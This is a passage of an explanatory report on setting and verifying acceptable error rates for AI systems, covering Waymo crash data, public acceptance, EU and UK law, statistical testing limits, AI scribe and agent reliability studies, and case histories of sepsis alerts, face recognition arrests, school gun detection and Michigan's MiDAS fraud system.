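An earlier, peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The main difficulty is that human drivers often don't report crashes, while companies had to report even a scraped bumper to the federal government until the rules changed in June 2025. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

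Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 78% were too minor to report. Of the rest, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. This method depends on judgment, but they counted doubtful cases as reportable, which works against Waymo. Their 68% estimate has a plausible range of 60% to 75%.

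The two analyses give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. Most of the rest probably comes from the area covered, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region and Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy streets where its cars operate. Waymo's choice is more suitable if those streets are that much more dangerous for human drivers, but it also makes the company look better. Even when Waymo's injury rate for all cities is compared with the much lower human rate from the IIHS study, its cars have 55% fewer injury crashes, so the existence of a reduction is much more certain than its size.

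Empty cars account for some of the difference too. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of crashes involving several companies' driverless cars with those involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless rate rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. They don't affect the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

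There is less evidence on the worst outcomes. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes against an expected 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

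There is little sign so far that Waymo has shifted the danger onto people outside its cars. It reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than for human drivers, but they had only three crashes to go on, so the true rate could be anything from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

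By these figures, Waymo is already near or above the 75% improvement in RAND's stricter policy, so the choice between 10% and 75% hardly affects its current service. The choice matters much more for newer companies, whose records are hard to judge because they publish little or no mileage. Waymo's record also applies only to the kinds of roads it has driven. Quartz (2026) notes that its cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

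#### Recalls and faults that crash rates miss

Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still repeat a serious mistake. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded repeated violations. Passing a stopped school bus doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits someone, but a careful driver would hardly ever do it. Waymo had also recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 because their software could let them drive into gates and chains. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change what they did after a collision. Most of these recalls were software updates, so the companies didn't need to take the cars back.

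When cars share software, a fault is easy to fix across the fleet, but it also affects every car. A bad update can make thousands of cars pass stopped school buses on the same morning. A limit on the average crash rate should therefore come with a list of specific mistakes that the system must not make repeatedly, even if they haven't hurt anyone yet. Mistakes that endanger children near schools are an obvious priority. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

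### Public acceptance

#### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk is acceptable from the risks society already tolerated. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities people choose, such as skiing, and for risks they can't easily avoid, such as those from electricity generation. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept chosen risks about 1,000 times as high as imposed ones.

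The factor of 1,000 is rough because it is based on a small number of activities and on the assumption that people knew the risks and could have refused them. The British limits described above allow workers only ten times as much risk as the public. But it makes sense to set stricter limits for people who haven't chosen the risk, and Primatech (2012), a consultancy, argues for cautious public limits for the same reason.

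Passengers in driverless cars choose to take the risk, but pedestrians have it imposed on them, just as they do with human drivers. If driverless cars reduce the risk to pedestrians as well as to passengers, pedestrians are better off, so the cars don't have to be 1,000 times as safe as human drivers to be fair to them.

#### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Each person saw levels of traffic risk for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and said whether they would accept them. The researchers compared the levels that the same share of each group accepted and estimated that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times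 lower than the current risk from traffic.

Being four to five times as safe means having 75% to 80% less risk. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet this standard, but its 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes would not. The comparison is loose because the survey didn't cover these types of crash. Neither reduction is close to the 99% that the stricter standard implies.

In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, identified two reasons for such demands. People distrust algorithms even when these perform as well as a person, and most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't seem safer than they are. The belief that one drives better than average can be correct. In the example above, where a tenth of drivers cause half of the crashes, nine drivers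 in ten are safer than average.

#### Whether these demands should bind

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths caused by human drivers. Smart Cities Dive also quotes him arguing that consistent data over millions of miles should count for more than a single viral video.

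He is right about the total. If regulators had enforced the demand for a hundredfold improvement, Waymo's cars would still be off the road, and by the company's figures about 840 more injury crashes would have happened over the same distance. Most people who made that demand in a survey probably weren't thinking of those extra crashes. People's stated demands are also a poor guide to what they will do once they have tried a product.

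But there are reasons not to ignore the public. A developer that releases a product people won't tolerate may lose it after one bad crash, as Cruise did. People are also entitled to care about things that a death count leaves out, such as whether anyone takes responsibility and whether the danger falls on people who gain nothing. It therefore seems best to let passengers decide whether to ride, and to give people outside the car a say through the regulator. The regulator could use surveys to find out which harms worry people most and where they want more evidence, without treating the number in a survey as a legal minimum.

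### What the law requires

The FAA's numbers are in guidance, and the agency will consider other ways to show that an aircraft is safe. The two main European laws on AI and automated driving don't set a maximum error rate.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. A provider could therefore declare 90% or 99.9%, and any dispute would be about whether that figure is appropriate for the system's purpose. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, watching for automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. The law doesn't set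 a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch, and the experiments described earlier show that they may catch few. Being able to stop the system also doesn't help when a mistake takes effect in half a second.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to cars, which have separate EU approval rules, but future versions of those rules must take the two articles into account.

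Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with the vehicles than without them. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver could meet the second aim but fail the first, because the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones.

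The British standard answers the objection about the low human baseline, but it is harder to measure. Police records count crashes by all kinds of driver, and nobody records how many miles the careful ones drive. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it says it can't produce a reliable real-world crash rate for such drivers. It has also compared its insurance claims with those for newer human-driven cars, which have better safety features. Its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so this stricter baseline made little difference. A regulator applying the British standard will have to choose a crash rate for the careful and competent driver, and a developer will have good reason to argue for a high one.

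## Showing that the error rate is as low as required

A team that has set a maximum error rate still has to show that its system stays within it. An error-free result isn't proof by itself, because a mediocre system can avoid errors on a short test by luck.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

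$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: with no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If a person needs four minutes to check each output, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year's work.

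The test has to be longer if the system fails along the way.

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The shortest test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. If the team plans to test 105,000 cases and allows up to five failures, the system's chance of passing rises to 57%.

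The team should set the length of the test in advance. If it repairs the system during the test, it has to start counting again, because the earlier results came from a different system. Repeating the test until the system passes is also unreliable, because a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-case test each time and will probably pass at least once in 14 attempts.

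### How far a driverless car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars for RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles without a death is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)} = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)} \approx 275\text{ million}.$$

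The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Even then, the test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and other questions would take much longer to answer.

| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
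|---|---:|---:|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence, and the last also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If the improvement is only a 5% reduction in deaths, the distance is 215 billion miles.

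Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a human driver, so a company can now cover the shortest of the distances needed to test the death rate. But its cars were already driving themselves on public roads, so those miles couldn't have served as proof before release. Its software also changed along the way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies, and that regulators should plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence comes in.

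### Why testing cannot prove the lowest rates

No practical test is long enough to show that a system meets the strictest limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

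Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers fixed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But separate teams can make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The engineers would therefore have to measure joint failures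 directly, and rates that low take too many runs to measure. A company that has one AI model check another has the same problem. If each model misses 1% of errors, the company can't assume that both miss only one in 10,000.

Testing is more practical for a system that makes decisions rarely but runs quickly. If it normally makes one decision a day but can make each decision in a tenth of a second during testing, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. A bank can run a loan model on thousands of old applications overnight. But somebody also has to find the right answer for each application, which is usually the slow part.

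Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical software is often required to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. Even a record without failures gives limited assurance. Someone who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees a system run for a year without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of getting through the next year without a failure.

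#### What other evidence can add

These arguments apply to extremely low error rates, which most AI products don't need. A team with a limit of 1 error in 1,000 can test for it with about 3,000 error-free trials. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that a team that could measure it but only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but recognises that showing such high reliability this way is very difficult.

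When the required error rate is too low to confirm by testing, a team needs reasons to believe that a failure can't happen or can't do much harm. For example, a customer-service agent might issue refunds through a short, ordinary program that blocks any payment above $100. An engineer can check every path through that program, and it limits the loss from each wrong refund to $100 however badly the AI model behaves.

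The claim also has to be specific. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. An engineer can check a claim that the refund agent never pays out more than $100 without approval, but not a claim that it is "safe".

### How the definition of an error changes the rate

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an error rate depends on the reviewer. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, and collected 565 notes, most in August 2026. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived affected 31.3% of the notes.

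The researchers then took about a fifth of the notes and compared the results under different reviewers and instructions. The evidence was the same each time.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject the finding if the note is at all defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Same | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a tiebreak | Same | 10.3% | 27.8% |
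| Claude Opus 5 | Keep the finding if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instruction. Using a different model with the same instruction roughly doubles the lower figure.

Neither figure is the true rate. One clinician agreed with 20 of the 21 confirmed errors in a sample, and another agreed with 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be errors, which suggests that doctors' standard is closer to the one that flags 97% of notes. But the clinicians agreed with almost every finding they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept a flag.

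The lower count also favours errors that a reviewer can settle from the text, so it isn't just a count of the errors that matter. The two strict reviewers and their tiebreak upheld 32% of the possible errors in doses and measurements, but only 6% of the possible omissions. In a sample of rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy section would still miss one recorded elsewhere.

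A reported error rate also depends on the unit of measurement and on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If such sentences were spread independently, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor that claims to capture 90.2% of the relevant information but counts missing information only if it is major or critical.

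### Test conditions and the people behind an average

The error rate in a clinic may differ from 31.3%. The consultations were recorded, simulated or invented. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which probably raised the error rate, because the software made up names and dates that a record might have supplied. Without those errors, the rate is 24.8%. Real consultations are longer and messier, which could push the rate up again. The researchers also couldn't find out which version of each product they were testing, so a clinic can't be sure it is buying the same software.

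The average hides large differences between the sources of the consultations:

| Source | Notes | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---:|---:|
| British primary care, with real clinicians and actors as patients | 228 | 43.4% |
| American outpatient visits | 180 | 28.3% |
| Scenarios that the researchers wrote | 157 | 17.2% |

A vendor that tested only on invented scenarios like these could report an error rate of 17%, while a British practice with consultations like the recorded ones would get errors in 43% of its notes. Even the overall average of 31% would be far too low for that practice. The sources differ in too many ways to show what causes the gap, but a buyer still needs to know that it exists.

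A test can have enough trials overall but too few for a small group. If a system passes 30,000 trials without a failure, but only 300 of them involve people with a particular accent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on that group's error rate, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the system meets the limit for ten separate groups takes 30,000 trials without a failure for each, or 300,000 in total.

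### Tasks with many steps

If each step of an agent's task has an independent chance p of going wrong, and nobody repairs the errors, the share of n-step tasks without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that is 99% accurate per step completes only 37% of 100-step tasks without an error. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, 90% of 100-step tasks end with no uncorrected errors.

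Errors may also cluster in difficult tasks. More than 37% of tasks would then be free of errors, but few of the difficult ones would be. A team that tests whole tasks doesn't have to guess how often errors are repaired or how much they cluster. If 300 tested tasks all succeed, the team can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of tasks go wrong, however many steps each one takes.

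#### Measuring the reliability of agents

Most tests run each task once, so they can't show whether an agent would succeed again. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance on every task. Both have 60% accuracy. But if each attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 60% of tasks, and the second on only about 8%.

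Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models for this kind of difference and presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. They measured four dimensions of reliability:

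- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result each time. It remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence shows when it will fail. Calibration improved in recent models. On GAIA, however, the models became no better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, and some of the newest were worse.
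- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. Violations fell in recent models. The most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months in which the models came out. Overall reliability, which combines the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Opus 5, and these results can't show whether they are more reliable.

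The researchers acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with a single set of supporting software and used a language model to judge safety. Their choice of measures was partly subjective. Where they could, they used a setting that reduces randomness, so agents with other settings may be less consistent than the results suggest.

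The airline benchmark also has only 26 tasks, so even a model that completed all of them could have a true failure rate of about 11%. Running each task five times helps measure consistency but doesn't add new tasks.

Companies can't yet state an aviation-style failure rate for agents. Rabanser and colleagues explain that such a rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. A general-purpose agent has none of these, although a company that uses one only for refunds could specify all three.

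### What higher reliability costs

An agent that succeeds half the time on long tasks may be dependable only on much shorter ones. The research organisation METR measures this with time horizons, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

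For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondhand report. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortens the tasks by a factor of at least five. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, extrapolation gives a 99% horizon of only about four minutes.

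METR warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so a few successes or failures could change the estimate a lot. METR (2026) also warns that a time horizon describes how much human work a task would require, not how long an AI can work independently. The AI usually finishes much faster than a human would.

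### A checklist for a vendor's accuracy claim

1. What counts as an error? Ask for the reviewers' written instructions and some examples of findings they rejected. If the vendor used an AI reviewer, ask which model it was and how often people agreed with it.
2. What is the percentage a share of? Convert errors per word, sentence or step into errors per document or completed task. For a product that flags rare cases, ask for precision at the base rate you expect.
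3. How many cases were in the test, and how many went wrong? If none did, divide three by the number of cases. A perfect score on 200 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%.
4. Where did the cases come from? They should resemble your own in difficulty, language and recording quality, and the vendor shouldn't have used them to develop the product.
5. What is the result for the worst-served group, and how many cases is it based on? If the vendor has only an average, treat the group's error rate as unknown.
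6. Did the system decline any cases, or did a person correct its output before scoring? Ask for the coverage and the raw error rate.
7. Does the agent succeed every time? Ask for repeated runs of whole tasks, including reworded requests, and for the worst thing it did when it failed.
8. Which version did the vendor test, and when? The contract should require notice of updates and a new test after any major one.
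9. What is the comparison? An error rate for AI notes doesn't show whether they are worse than doctors' own notes unless the same reviewers scored both.
10. What happens on your own cases? A small trial can reveal a serious problem but may not separate similar products. In the scribe study, 115 notes gave a plausible range of 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products ten percentage points apart.

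## What went wrong in systems approved on accuracy alone

Four American detection systems caused serious trouble after release: a hospital warning system for sepsis, police face recognition, a gun detector for schools and a program that accused people of benefit fraud. Only the sepsis model and the face recognition software had good test results. Buyers of the other two seem to have relied less on accuracy figures than on what the product was supposed to do. A modest test under working conditions would probably have revealed the problem in all four cases.

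### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and fast treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported the model's performance as an area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83%, not as accuracy. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

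In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 63%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The remaining counts in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
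| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. It was 80% accurate, while a program that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught hadn't received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

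Doctors and nurses could filter out a false alarm by examining the patient, usually within minutes, but a missed case produced no alert for them to check. Wong and colleagues documented one harm, wasted attention, which can make staff slower to respond to the alerts that matter. They did not measure whether any patient died because of the model.

The gap between the two AUCs comes mainly from what each side counted as sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way can score well by relying on a doctor's order for antibiotics, which doesn't help the doctor. When researchers used only data from before any treatment or medical test, the model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely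 used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but he doesn't consider that definition clinically meaningful.

A hospital could have discovered this by running the model with its scores hidden from staff and counting the patients it flagged before anyone suspected sepsis. At Michigan's rates, 1,000 stays would have included about 66 sepsis cases, and the model would have caught about 22 of them.

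#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC was 82–92%, and the new version beat the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the original.

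The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. At Michigan, the test also excluded the 30% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before the blood count that the model requires. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

Precision is lower still if an alert is supposed to mean that sepsis will begin soon. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours. The study was not designed to show whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

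### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Face recognition software ranks the photos in a database by how closely they resemble a given face. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2018, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million photos. NEC, a leading supplier, has since reported 0.07% in NIST's test with 12 million people. But these rates cover only searches for people who are in the database, mostly with clear, posed photos. A police search often starts with a grainy image from a security camera, and the person in it may not be in the database. If so, every photo the software returns is wrong, and a bigger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

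In 2019, the Michigan State Police used facial recognition software to search about 49 million photos for a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop. The software returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. The report carried a warning in capital letters that this was not a positive identification. Detroit police then showed six photos to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

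Detectives had months to check where Williams had been on the day of the theft, but they relied on a photo line-up instead. This was a poor check because the software had picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor who viewed the line-up was, in effect, judging the same resemblance. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, estimated that the software would name the wrong person about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. That was a rough remark at a public meeting, but it is probably closer to the error rate that mattered than NIST's 0.2%.

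Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up without other evidence. They also agreed to review their earlier cases. Elsewhere, the same mistake has continued:

- New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 for indecent exposure after a face match and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. He spent two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case that summer.
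- Officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. She was in jail for more than five months before bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. Her case became widely known in March 2026.

Detroit's rule would have required more evidence before the New York arrest. A warning on the match report, which Detroit already had in 2019, was not enough.

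Before using such software, a police force could test it on security camera images from solved cases, including some where the culprit isn't in the database, and count how often the top candidate is the culprit. It should also check the results for different groups. NIST reported in 2019 that many algorithms wrongly matched pairs of Asian or Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces.

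### A bag of crisps taken for a gun

In 2023, Baltimore County's public schools began using Omnilert, which searches camera images for guns. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described a platform that would spot possible firearms, verify them and start a lockdown automatically. Omnilert's chief executive stressed the value of automated response and mass communication.

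Guns in schools are rare, and most alerts are false alarms. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the system had sent thousands of alerts and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The district therefore had trained staff review each alert, and on 20 October 2025 they did their job. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

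- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the image and cancel the alert.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

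Police pointed guns at the student, Taki Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, by his account in The Baltimore Banner, and found a bag of Doritos.

The principal didn't know about the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district says principals receive alerts only for information, but the message gave this principal a link to a video of an apparent gunman. The inspector general found that someone who opened the link on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The reviewers had caught the mistake within two minutes, but nothing stopped other people from acting on the original alert.

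No accuracy test on images would have found this fault, but a drill would have had a good chance of finding it. The district could have sent a false alert on a quiet evening, had reviewers cancel it, and checked whether anyone still tried to call the police. It would have needed to tell precinct officers in advance.

The district responded mainly by retraining staff. The inspector general also recommended that everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. A more reliable fix would be to show each alert only to reviewers until they confirm it, and to release it automatically if nobody responds within a minute. This would slightly delay the response to a real gun, but principals wouldn't have to notice a second message.

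A few weeks later, another alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, but they found no weapon (WMAR, *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*). Four students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and several officials in November 2026 (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). They allege that the schools had no protocols to protect against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district did have a protocol, so the court may have to consider whether it was good enough.

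### Fraud accusations in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide many fraud cases by itself. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked MiDAS's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

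Estimates of the error rate depend on which cases reviewers examined. An early review of some of the cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The completed review, in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which the accused person hadn't appealed:

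| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

One cause was that the agency took the wages employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. If someone earned $6,000 in January and February, then lost their job and claimed benefits in March, their wages averaged about $460 for each of the quarter's 13 weeks, so they appeared to be working while claiming. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in an interim batch of 14,454 cases to this method.

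The agency later said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. A higher threshold would not have solved this problem, because data such as wage records could show an overpayment but not whether the person had lied or misunderstood a form.

In the computer-only cases, only the people accused could filter out mistakes, by appealing. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. People can't easily contest a charge they don't understand, and a 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

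The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement to compensate people who had been wrongly accused, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but only some were eligible for the settlement. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people share it, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

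If an investigator had examined 50 of the computer's findings before the agency sent any letters, they would probably have rejected about 42 of them. This test would have taken very little effort relative to the harm it could have prevented.

### What the cases share and where they differ

All four systems produced mostly wrong flags, but the mistakes got through for different reasons.

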